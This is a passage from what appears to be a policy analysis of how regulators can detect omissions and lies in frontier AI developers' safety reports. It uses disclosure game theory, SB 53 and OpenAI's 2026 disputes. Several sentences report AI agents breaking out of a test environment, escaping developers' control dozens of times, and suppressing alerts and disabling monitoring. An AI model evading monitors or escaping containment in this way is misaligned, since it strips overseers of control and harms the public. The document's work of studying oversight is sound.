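All 20 of the dangerous models, those below 0.2, belong to silent developers. Fifteen of these models have a result that the developer is hiding, and the other five have no result. Silence therefore raises the regulator's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to 40%, far below the near-certainty that unraveling would produce. The table shows what happens as developers become more likely to have a result.

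| Chance that a developer has a result | Results withheld | Silent developers out of 100 | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 71 | 28% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50 | 40% |
| 96% | Below 0.17 | 20 | 84% |
| 100% | Almost none | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Even a small chance that a missing result has an innocent explanation lets many developers withhold theirs. If 96 of 100 developers have a result, 16 of them withhold it, and regulators can't distinguish those 16 from the four that have none.

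A regulator can remove this cover by requiring each developer to list the tests it ran, even if the developer withholds some of the results. In the 75% case, the 25 developers without a result would say so, and the estimate for each of them would return to 20%. The 25 hiding a result would have to admit they had one. The regulator would then put the average safety of that second group at 0.167, so the safer developers in it would prefer to publish, and unraveling would start again within the group. The requirement also helps honest developers, who would no longer be suspected of hiding results.

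A developer could still lie about whether it ran a test, but regulators can check that factual claim against computing logs and employees' accounts more easily than they can check an opinion about safety. SB 53 requires summaries but not a list of every test, so someone who reads three summaries can't tell whether the developer ran three tests or five.

### Secrets, and readers who trust too much

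Some developers have a good reason not to publish a result. A full account of a biological weapons test could help somebody make a weapon, and a description of a monitoring system could help an attacker get around it. Competitors may also learn something valuable.

Suppose that every developer has a result, but publishing it harms the developer as much as a 0.25 fall in its perceived safety. Developers with results below 0.50 will then stay silent. The silent developers average 0.25, so a developer at exactly 0.50 would gain 0.25 in perceived safety by publishing, which would only offset the harm. Silence would again imply a 40% chance of danger.

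Disclosing information privately to the regulator removes much of the risk of exposing secrets to rivals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties over secure channels. A developer that refuses this arrangement can no longer say it is protecting secrets from rivals. It may still be worried about what the regulator would do with the information, and that is the reason that matters when interpreting what a report leaves out.

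The regulator also has to be suspicious enough of omissions, and experiments suggest that readers often aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), pairs of participants played a disclosure game over 45 rounds. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses. If unraveling were complete, only senders with a 1 would leave the report blank, and every receiver would guess 1 on seeing a blank.

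Senders usually reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers who saw a blank guessed too high on average, so senders gained by hiding more than just the lowest number. A sender with a 2, for example, gains by leaving a blank whenever the receiver would then guess above 2. Receivers became more suspicious when the researchers told them the true number after each round. A regulator seldom gets such feedback, because it may never learn what a developer left out.

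Erlei and colleagues found a related weakness among people choosing AI tools. Participants could delegate a series of decisions, each to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, they used the systems too little when few were poor and too much when many were. They learned only slightly over ten rounds. The researchers decided what to reveal, so participants didn't have to consider a seller's motives. Officials may also read more carefully than consumers. Still, the errors suggest that people don't adjust their trust enough to how common bad products are.

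Developers withhold more when a regulator trusts them too much. If a regulator in Dye's model ignored silence and kept its estimate at 0.50, developers would withhold every result below 0.50 instead of below one third. With 75% of developers holding results, about 63 in 100 developers would be silent, and 32% of the silent developers' models would be dangerous, though the regulator would still believe that only 20% were.

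### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Regulators could require developers to disclose every test result, but a developer can avoid that duty by not running the test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows how a disclosure law can lead a seller not to test its product. Under such a law, buyers can believe a seller who says it didn't test, because a seller with a result would have had to reveal it. Without the law, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding something, and the seller may have to test and publish the result to dispel that suspicion.

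The previous section's figures show how this could work in AI. Early release is worth $125 million, and a disaster would cost $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $2 billion. Suppose the regulator can hold a model back, and a free test would show for certain whether the model is above the threshold. If an untested model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold, and a 5% chance of causing the disaster if it is, its overall chance of causing the disaster is 1%, which is within the regulator's limit of 1.25%.

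If the developer doesn't test, the regulator allows the release, and the developer expects to gain $125 million less 1% of $2 billion, or $105 million. If it tests and must disclose the result, it has an 80% chance of an early release and expects $100 million. Testing would therefore cost the developer $5 million on average, so it doesn't test, even though testing would stop the release of dangerous models and raise the expected benefit to society from $25 million to $100 million.

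The developer's choice changes if the regulator bars the release of untested models. It then stands to make $100 million if it tests and nothing if it doesn't, so it tests. A duty to disclose therefore works better with a duty to test.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, pointed out that sellers who can hide bad results may test too much, since they can use only the good ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a trade-off for dangerous products. Consumers do better under mandatory disclosure if companies' knowledge is fixed, but companies learn more if they may withhold bad news, so either rule can be better. In their model, the choice of rule stops mattering if companies must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were at fault. That is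 little help with catastrophic AI risks, because a developer could go bankrupt long before paying for all the damage.

There are signs of this problem in AI. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining it closely. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

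A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, shows how the lack of a good test can favour a developer. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as high, and critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, and that the model had not demonstrated this ability. Gallagher reports that OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate the ability. If so, the fact that the model had not demonstrated it is weak reassurance, and OpenAI had little reason to hurry to build a better test.

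A developer can satisfy a duty to test with an easy test that finds nothing, so the regulator, or a body it trusts, has to set a minimum standard for the test and for the effort that goes into bringing out a model's abilities. The duty to disclose should also cover trial runs. Otherwise a developer could try a test privately and run the official version only when it expected a good result.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

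In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out assessments that its own rules called for. The group compared what OpenAI had promised to assess with what the company published when it released its models.

The promises come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are in tiers from 1 to 3. For example, a model at tier 2 for loss of control could reliably escape detection across various evaluation methods.

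In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project found OpenAI had published no tiers for three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project considers these omissions at least three violations of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

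OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that it shares its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, and that its Preparedness Framework, an older document, remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had published evaluations under that framework and given Astra its highest rating, "critical", for cyber capability. But according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

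The wording of the newer framework supports only part of the accusation. OpenAI commits to reviewing the tiers when it decides whether to accept a risk, and to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting. It doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for every category. It uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", defines none for harmful manipulation, and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

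The gaps therefore differ in seriousness. The missing tier for manipulation matters little, because OpenAI had not defined any tiers for it. The missing cyber tier for Astra is partly a labelling problem, since readers could see the "critical" rating. A regulator should pursue the gap on loss of control, because SB 53 requires developers to summarise their assessments of that risk at release, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July.

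OpenAI may have assigned a loss-of-control tier and kept it private, covered the risk under another heading, or never made the assessment. Outsiders face the same uncertainty as the regulator in Dye's model. A regulator could reduce it by asking OpenAI in writing whether it assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier before release and, if so, when and which one.

California has since taken legal action against OpenAI, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The case may not resolve the question of the missing tiers.

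The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts this with only 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. In a statement to NPR for *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

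These are allegations, and the two figures may not count the same kind of event. If they do, the public account left out about two thirds of the incidents. Someone who read the 27 careful descriptions could have thought OpenAI was being open without knowing the total. A regulator should therefore ask for the total number of incidents, and how the developer defines an incident, before reading the examples.

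### Models that developers use internally

Omissions are hardest to spot when a model is used only inside the company, because no customer can test it. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 requires developers to regularly summarize the risks from internal use but doesn't specify what information they should disclose.

The definition of "internal" can hide important facts. Many researchers apply the term only to models that outsiders can't use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that a developer uses for privileged work, such as training new models, testing them or maintaining its core systems, even if the public can use it. Under the narrower definition, a developer could truthfully report that it had no internal models while a publicly available one was rewriting the code that trained its successor.

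OpenAI's framework is also narrow in scope, but in a different way. For the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, it covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally. A regulator should ask which cases those are. Internal models do pose this risk. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the state's account of an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

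Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers should report on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Useful details include how long models work without human direction, what share of the company's computing goes to internal models, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. They propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. Reports tied to a model's release would miss ongoing research not directly connected to that model.

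Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that others can later use against them. This argument is more convincing for false statements than for omissions, because a developer that never mentions how much code its models change without human review has made no statement that others could contradict. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report on internal use, and they cite a better arrangement in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

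### A checklist for finding omissions

A regulator can make most of these checks without specialist knowledge of the model.

1. List every risk that the developer's framework promises to assess, and look for each one in the report. If the developer has several frameworks, start with the one it relies on to comply with the law.
2. Compare the report with the developer's previous one. Ask about any test, threshold or category that has disappeared.
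3. For each missing result, ask in writing whether the developer ran the test. "We have no result to report" doesn't answer the question.
4. Ask for totals, including the number of test runs, abandoned trials and known incidents.
5. Check that the developer tested the version it released. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that Google initially defended an updated "Deep Think" mode by citing evaluations of an older model, then said it had done further tests.
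6. If the developer cites secrecy, offer to receive the material privately.
7. If it did not test for a danger, ask who made that decision and what a bad result would have obliged the company to do.
8. For models in internal use, ask the four questions that Charnock and colleagues put first. How do the models' capabilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards apply to them? Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them? What share of changes to the training of frontier models does a human expert review, and by what method?

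## Judging whether future dealings keep a developer truthful

A developer that could mislead the regulator today may still report truthfully, because it will need the regulator to believe its next report. Whether this incentive is strong enough depends on how much the developer would gain by lying, how likely the lie is to be discovered, how many more times the two will deal with each other, and how much the developer would lose if the regulator stopped believing it. Even rough estimates of these can show whether the regulator can rely on the relationship to keep the developer truthful.

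### How big a lie the future can deter

Suppose that the regulator's trust is worth 1 to the developer in each dealing. With a discount factor of 0.9, trust in the next dealing is worth 0.9 today, trust in the one after that is worth 0.81, and so on. If the dealings never end, these values add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9. The developer loses this only if the lie comes to light. At a detection rate of 0.3 its expected loss is 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, so a lie worth less than that doesn't pay. In general, the developer has no reason to lie as long as

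gain from the lie ≤ detection rate × discounted value of being believed later

If only four dealings remain after this one, later trust is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 3.1, and it can deter only lies worth 0.93 or less. The table shows how this limit changes with the developer's patience and the detection rate.

| Discount factor | Detection rate | Largest lie that endless dealings deter | Largest lie that four remaining dealings deter |
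|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 1.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.98 | 0.3 | 14.7 | 1.14 |

How much a developer cares about the future matters a lot when its dealings with the regulator have no end, but very little when few remain. With four dealings left and a detection rate of 0.3, even a developer that cared about the future as much as the present would tell a lie worth more than 1.2. Doubling the detection rate doubles the value above which a developer would lie, however many dealings remain.

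If dealings are quarterly, a discount factor of 0.9 means the developer values trust a year from now at 66% of trust today. Ordinary interest rates would give a factor closer to 0.98. The lower figure allows for the chance that the law changes, the company is sold or a rival overtakes it, any of which could make the regulator's trust worth less.

The calculation also assumes that a lie, if discovered at all, is discovered before the next dealing. If discovery took four more dealings, and the regulator still believed the developer during them, endless dealings would deter a lie worth up to 1.77 instead of 2.7, and four remaining dealings would deter nothing.

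In the running example, a developer with a dangerous model expects to gain $125 million from early release and lose $100 million from a possible disaster, so a successful lie is worth $25 million. If the regulator holds back every model whose report it doesn't believe, being believed lets a truthful developer release early the 80% of its models that are safe, which is worth $100 million per dealing on average. The lie is therefore worth 0.25 times as much as being believed in one dealing, well below the limit of 0.93 for four remaining dealings. But if the false report also brought in $75 million from investors in a one-off funding round, the lie would be worth $100 million, which raises the ratio to 1, and four remaining dealings would not deter the developer from lying.

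### When both sides can see the end

Even 0.93 is an upper bound, because it assumes that the regulator's trust is worth something to the developer in all four remaining dealings. In the last one, the developer has no future trust to protect, so it will lie if it has bad news. A regulator that understands this will ignore the last report. The developer then has trust to lose in only three dealings, and the limit falls from 0.93 to 0.73. The same argument then applies to the third dealing, the second and the first, so the limit falls to 0.51, then to 0.27, and finally to zero.

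Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, reason backward from the last match of a laboratory experiment with fifteen matches between changing partners. They prove that the threat of distrust spreading through the group can't keep senders fully truthful in the last match. If participants can manage only full truthfulness or none, they can't be truthful in the fourteenth match either, and so on back to the first.

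The argument fails if neither side knows which dealing will be the last. SB 53 has no end date, so the law itself doesn't set a last dealing. But a switch to a federal standard could end the reporting relationship with a few months' notice. A developer may also know that the relationship will end when the regulator doesn't, for example because of a planned sale of the company.

A developer can also stay truthful when both sides know which dealing is the last, provided that dealing has more than one equilibrium. In Crawford and Sobel's game with a bias of 0.05, the regulator can act on three distinct reports or ignore them all, and both are equilibria. The developer's average loss, in the squared differences the game uses, is 0.018 if the regulator acts on the reports and 0.086 if it ignores them. The regulator can therefore promise to ignore the last report if it has caught an earlier lie.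 At a detection rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, a lie in the second-to-last dealing would raise the developer's expected loss from the last one by 0.018. If the regulator would otherwise believe an exact score in the second-to-last dealing, the developer would gain only 0.0025 by exaggerating it, so it would tell the truth. This doesn't work for a developer that wants release whatever the risk, because the regulator can't learn anything from its last report, whether or not it has caught a lie.

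A regulator's doubt about a developer's motives also encourages truthful reporting. If the regulator thinks the developer may be honest on principle, an opportunistic developer has a reason to report honestly until their dealings are close to ending.

### A release worth more than all later trust

Suppose a developer's next funding round and several large contracts depend on its flagship model, and a false report would gain it $1 billion. If the regulator's trust is worth $100 million to the developer per dealing, then at a discount factor of 0.9, that trust is worth only $900 million over endless future dealings. The developer would therefore lie even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of detection were 0.3, only a discount factor above 0.97 would deter it.

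Many truthful reports about minor releases are weak evidence of what the developer will do when the stakes are ten times higher. Before relying on future dealings to keep the developer truthful, a regulator should compare what the developer stands to gain from this report with what it gains from a typical one. A pending share sale, a rival's launch or a contract that depends on the release date suggests that it has much more to gain than usual.

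Rising stakes can strengthen the relationship. If trust becomes 5% more valuable with each dealing, the limit for endless dealings rises from 2.7 to about 5.2, because the developer has more to lose later. The danger is a single release that matters much more than those after it. A developer that expects one model to decide the race with its rivals will put little value on the regulator's opinion afterwards.

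### Whether the threat to stop listening hurts anyone

So far we have assumed that a developer caught lying loses the benefit of the regulator's trust. Whether it would lose that benefit depends on what the regulator does when it has no report it can believe. The table shows the average gain per dealing in the running example.

| What happens | Developer's average gain | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|
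| Developer tells the truth, regulator believes it | $100 million | $100 million |
| Regulator ignores reports and lets every model out | $105 million | $25 million |
| Regulator ignores reports and holds every model back | $0 | $0 |

If the regulator only stops listening to the developer, it falls back on its original estimate of 20%, which is low enough for it to allow every model to be released. Being ignored therefore doesn't punish the developer, which makes $5 million more than it did by telling the truth.

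More generally, Wilson and Vespa prove in their appendix that in a broad class of games, no amount of patience makes the threat of being ignored strong enough to keep a sender fully truthful. The senders in these games always want a higher action from the receiver, and they are either averse or indifferent to risk. A receiver who stops listening takes a fixed action based on its initial beliefs, and such a sender likes that at least as much as the varying actions that follow honest reports.

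Holding every model back would hurt the developer, but it would also cost society the $100 million per dealing that honest reporting brings. And the states' frontier AI laws don't give their regulators the power to hold models back. If a California official stops believing a developer, the official can ask more questions or call the attorney general, but avoiding that may be worth far less than $100 million to the developer.

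### Why the regulator may forgive

Suppose the regulator does have the power and uses it after catching a lie. The developer can then propose a fresh start, offering truthful reports in return for the regulator's trust. Both sides would gain $100 million per dealing if the regulator accepted. If the developer expects the regulator to accept, the threat won't deter it from lying.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, ask how much truthfulness survives when the two sides can renegotiate in this way. Their example is a minister who can't replace a long-serving official because nobody else has the information. They call an arrangement renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both sides would want to swap for another situation possible under the same arrangement. In the standard theory of repeated games, a patient developer can be kept fully truthful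 while the regulator makes full use of what it learns. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no renegotiation-proof arrangement comes close to this if the two sides' interests conflict at all and the regulator has exactly one best decision for each set of facts.

A punishment must leave the regulator at least as well off as it was before the lie, or the regulator will also want to renegotiate. But the regulator already does as well as it can when the developer reports the full truth and the regulator acts on all of it. A punishment can match that outcome only if the developer keeps reporting truthfully and the regulator keeps believing the reports, which gives the developer the same chance to lie again.

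The regulator can avoid this problem by giving something up in normal times. In the running example, suppose it allows the release of about 6% of the models that the developer honestly reports as dangerous. Society's average gain falls from $100 million to $95.5 million. After a lie, the regulator stops doing this and instead holds back about 4.5% of the models reported as safe. Society's average gain is still $95.5 million, so the regulator has no reason to back down. The developer gets at most $100.3 million during the punishment, even if it lies every time. Releasing slightly more of the dangerous models in normal times would make honesty strictly better for the developer.

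To keep a developer truthful, the regulator must ignore a larger share of honest warnings as their interests diverge. Kivinen and Kuzmics also study a yes-or-no game in which the developer wants approval whether or not the model is dangerous, and the regulator considers wrongly approving a model as bad as wrongly stopping one. With a 20% chance of danger, their formula implies that the regulator could act on at most 56% of honest warnings. At that rate, it would decide correctly 91% of the time, compared with 80% if it approved everything.

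A regulator could realistically offer a faster review or lighter conditions to a developer that reports a problem itself, but it could not openly reward candour by allowing the release of dangerous models. The theory implies that developers will eventually stop admitting problems to a regulator that uses every admission against them to the full.

Even so, a long relationship can greatly reduce the regulator's loss in these models. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a regulator that ignores the developer has an average loss of 0.083, and it can't do better in a single dealing once the bias reaches 0.25. Kivinen and Kuzmics find that in the repeated game, the best renegotiation-proof arrangement on the efficient frontier cuts the loss to about 0.017, however large the bias becomes.

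That figure assumes that the developer is very patient and that the truth comes out after every dealing. Their main model makes a stronger assumption, that each side can see the other's whole strategy, including what the developer would have said if the facts had been different. They show that most of the results still hold if both sides see only the actual facts, the report and the decision. For AI, even that is a strong assumption, since nobody may ever learn whether a model that caused no disaster was above the threshold. Weaker evidence undermines the compromise, because a regulator can't punish a lie it never discovers, but the negative result still holds.

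The model may be too pessimistic about threats. It has only one regulator and one developer, whereas a regulator that deals with five developers has to consider what the other four will learn if it backs down. A rule can also take the decision away from the official. If the law required outside tests for two years after any false report, the developer would have nobody to renegotiate with.

### What people do in a repeated reporting game

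Laboratory evidence supports the idea that truthfulness requires a bargain between the parties as well as the prospect of future dealings. In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020), senders learned whether an investment was good or bad and then advised a receiver, who could invest fully, partly or not at all. Senders always earned more when the receiver invested more. Pairs played repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.75, and honest reporting was a possible equilibrium.

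In the later matches, senders with bad news told the truth only 26% of the time, so receivers mostly hedged with a partial investment. Across the whole experiment, senders lied somewhat less to a fixed partner than to changing ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another version, receivers also saw what the sender would have said if the news had been different. This made lying much easier to spot, but truthfulness rose only to 32%, which was not a clear improvement.

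When the pairs could chat beforehand, senders told the truth about bad news 80% of the time. In most chats, the pair mentioned the same deal, in which the sender would tell the truth and the receiver would still invest partly after bad news. Wilson and Vespa call this payment for honesty an "information rent", and it resembles the concession in Kivinen and Kuzmics' theory. Only about 7% of the chats that mentioned the deal included an explicit punishment for breaking it.

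The participants played for small sums and knew every result, so the percentages don't apply to AI companies. But the experiment suggests that a regulator shouldn't expect repeated filings alone to make a developer honest. If California's Office of Emergency Services never replies to a summary, a developer can't know whether admitting a problem will bring help, questions or a lawsuit.

### How an independent source changes the regulator's position

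Kivinen and Kuzmics assume for their result that the developer is the only expert. In one of their examples, the regulator can hurt the developer without hurting itself, which makes full truthfulness possible again. An independent source of information can put a regulator in roughly that position.

Suppose an outside laboratory can test models as accurately and quickly as the developer. After the developer lies, the regulator ignores its reports and relies on the laboratory, which the developer pays $10 million per model. Society still gains $100 million per dealing and the developer gains $90 million, so the regulator has no reason to go back to relying on the developer's reports.

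The threat is believable but mild. At a detection rate of 0.3, the prospect of losing $10 million in every future dealing deters a lie worth up to $27 million if the dealings never end, which is just enough to deter the $25 million lie in the running example. With four dealings left, it deters a lie worth only up to $9.3 million. To deter the $25 million lie in that case, the regulator would need a higher detection rate, a more expensive consequence or an added fine.

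Outside tests are also unlikely to be as good as the developer's own. If they miss some dangerous models, a regulator that relies on them takes on some risk, and the developer regains some bargaining power. A second expert doesn't guarantee the truth either. In an experiment with several senders, Vespa and Wilson (2016) found that participants usually passed on only part of what they knew, even though full disclosure was possible in theory. Still, even a moderately good second source makes it practical for a regulator to distrust the developer, which often isn't practical without one.

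### Many audiences for one report

A developer may have more to lose by lying than its dealings with any one regulator suggest. California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission will all receive reports on the same models. Business customers want suppliers that don't cause scandals, investors want no hidden liabilities, and many employees joined because they care about safety. A developer that lies to one of these groups can lose the trust of all of them.

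Suppose there are five such audiences, and each one's trust is worth 1 per dealing. If three of them each have an independent 30% chance of discovering a lie, the chance that at least one does is 66%. Endless dealings would then deter a lie worth almost 30, and four remaining dealings would deter one worth about 10. That is enough to deter a lie about the flagship release, which no relationship with a single regulator could do. The last-dealing problem also becomes less serious, because the relationships end at different times.

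OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this argument some support. Within about five months of the Hugging Face intrusion, the EU's AI Office had opened an investigation, the Midas Project had compared the company's releases with its promises, and California had sued. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier cases in which publicity changed a company's behaviour. Google corrected its AI search feature after it recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. After The Guardian reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings, Apple apologised and let users choose whether staff could review them.

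But in these cases, outsiders could see the damage or someone inside had talked. The Hugging Face intrusion had a victim, and anyone could read the pizza advice. Outsiders can't see a bad result in a developer's own laboratory. If all five audiences depend on the same report, they don't have independent chances of catching a lie, and the detection rate stays near 30%. Employees are the main other source of information, but a developer can try to silence them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' third case is a Vox investigation of OpenAI contracts that barred departing staff from disparaging the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story appeared.

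The audiences also want different things. Investors who learn that a developer understated a risk may be angry, or glad that it released its product first. A lie that pleases them raises the developer's gain as well as its possible loss. Customers who want a more capable model may not care about a missed test for loss of control. If the regulator is the only audience that would punish the lie, the limit for endless dealings returns to 2.7, however many people read the report.

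Experiments give little reason to assume that a wider audience makes reports more honest. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a second audience changed what senders told the first. A developer may write a blander report for a wide audience than for a regulator alone. Concern for reputation can also distort reports if the developer mainly wants to look competent. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, an experiment with forecasters who wanted to seem well informed, found widespread misreporting even where telling the truth could have been an equilibrium.

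Theory is more encouraging where readers eventually get some evidence of the truth. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) models a long-lived sender facing a series of short-lived receivers, where everyone sees a noisy signal of the truth after each dealing. The sender can do as well as if it had committed to a reporting policy in advance, but only if the best such policy is honest.

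The argument that dealing with many audiences keeps a developer truthful is strongest for public incidents and weakest for tests and internal use. A regulator can strengthen this argument by comparing the filings it receives with those other authorities receive, and by making sure that employees can contact it. Otherwise, the regulator should count an audience only if that audience could discover the particular lie in question and would punish it.

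### Models in which companies copy what pays

One group of researchers has used evolutionary game theory to model AI regulation. In these models, users, developers or regulators switch to whatever is working better for others like them, rather than calculating far ahead. The models show which habits can last, given assumptions about what each player gains and loses.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. A developer benefits from making its product safe only if the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. With a penalty of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, the two shares multiplied together must exceed a third.

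In the basic model, regulators who don't enforce the rules still receive funding whenever users adopt AI, so enforcement only costs them money. They stop enforcing, and even a severe penalty has no effect because nobody imposes it.

Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, which produces some safe development if the product isn't too risky for users. But the reward shrinks as developers improve, since there are fewer violations to catch. In the second, users know each regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI under a bad one, so regulators have to enforce the rules to keep their funding. This works if enforcement costs little enough compared with that funding. If funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, regulators gain by enforcing once an eighth of users behave this way. If enforcement costs 5, funding alone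 can never cover it.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave regulators out of their model and ask whether news coverage can make developers act safely. Users can pay for a good news source that identifies unsafe developers 90% of the time, follow a free one that is right half the time, or decide without either. If all users followed the good source, developers would do better by being safe whenever (2q − 1) × the benefit of adoption exceeded the cost of safety, where q is the source's accuracy. With a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1, the source would have to be right more than 62.5% of the time.

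Once most products are safe, however, users stop paying for news and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then take advantage of them, and good reporting becomes valuable again. Under one set of assumptions, this cycle continued when half of the developers were safe at the start, but safe development died out when 45% were. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6% ended with only unsafe developers and no adoption. Simulations with smaller populations and random changes of behaviour could escape from that state. How real scandals change developers' incentives is still an open question, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models.

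Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the simple players in Alalawi and colleagues' game with language models. In ten-round games with GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation and trust fell at first and then recovered. In single-round games, letting users judge regulators by their reputation increased trust with GPT-4o and reduced it with Mistral Large. The results differ between the two models, both now outdated, so the study is poor evidence about how companies behave.

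The model in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a regulator's position. It treats trust as checking less often. Some users check a developer every time until it has behaved safely for several rounds in a row, then check only occasionally. In the model, products stay safe and widely used if the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the cost of safety and users can sustain at least occasional checks. If users stop checking, developers can shift more of the risk onto them.

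All these models concern whether a product is safe, and none of them includes a developer who writes a false report. They also assume that users suffer the harm and can respond by not adopting the product. A catastrophe would hurt many people who had never used the product, so customers have less reason to punish a developer for risking one. And in Bashir and colleagues' model, a user who checks an unsafe product always recognises it and stops using it after one round. A regulator with a 30% chance of catching each lie can't relax its checks after a few clean rounds, because a developer that lied in three straight reports would have a 34% chance of going undetected.

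## Judging what a clean record proves

A developer's record of true reports is stronger evidence of honesty when a dishonest developer would have been less likely to produce the same record. A dishonest developer will also have a clean record if it has not yet had a good enough reason to lie. This matters because a regulator will give more weight to a new report from a developer whose earlier reports were true.

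### Telling the truth until it pays to lie

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend who shares the listener's interests or an enemy who wants the listener to decide wrongly. After each piece of advice, the listener learns whether it was true, so a single lie exposes an enemy.

An enemy therefore weighs what it would gain by lying now against what it would gain from being believed later. It tells the truth while little is at stake and lies when a lot is. Until it lies, its record looks exactly like a friend's. Sobel uses the theory to explain how people can work together for years without a binding contract, and when one of them gains by exploiting a good reputation.

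In his account, advisers become credible by giving information that is both accurate and valuable. A developer that correctly lists the languages its model supports has told the regulator nothing it needed to know, and a dishonest developer would have given the same list.

An AI developer that misleads a regulator is usually less hostile than the enemy in Sobel's "A Theory of Credibility", whose interests are directly opposed to those of the person it advises. The developer wants to release its model, and the regulator wants that too if the model is safe. An opportunistic developer will therefore truthfully report that a safe model is safe, so only admissions that hurt its chances of release can distinguish it from an honest one.

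### Updating the 20% estimate

Suppose the regulator in the running example puts the chance of danger at 20% and the chance that the developer is honest at 50%. An opportunistic developer will report "below the threshold" whatever its tests find, because the release is worth a lot.

Only the honest half of developers will then admit that a model is dangerous. A report of "below" therefore lowers the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 11%, as in the earlier calculation.

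Now suppose that the developer has previously sent four reports of minor faults in its safeguards, and the regulator has confirmed all four. An opportunist with the same faults would have reported each one truthfully 80% of the time. If h is the chance that the developer is honest and t is the chance that an opportunist would have told the truth, each confirmed report changes h as follows:

new h = h / (h + (1 − h) × t)

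After four reports, the chance that the developer is honest has risen from 50% to 71%. If the developer now reports that its model is below the threshold, the regulator's estimate of danger falls to 6.8%. But if opportunists always admit small faults (t = 1), the record is no evidence of honesty, so the chance of honesty stays at 50% and the estimate at 11%.

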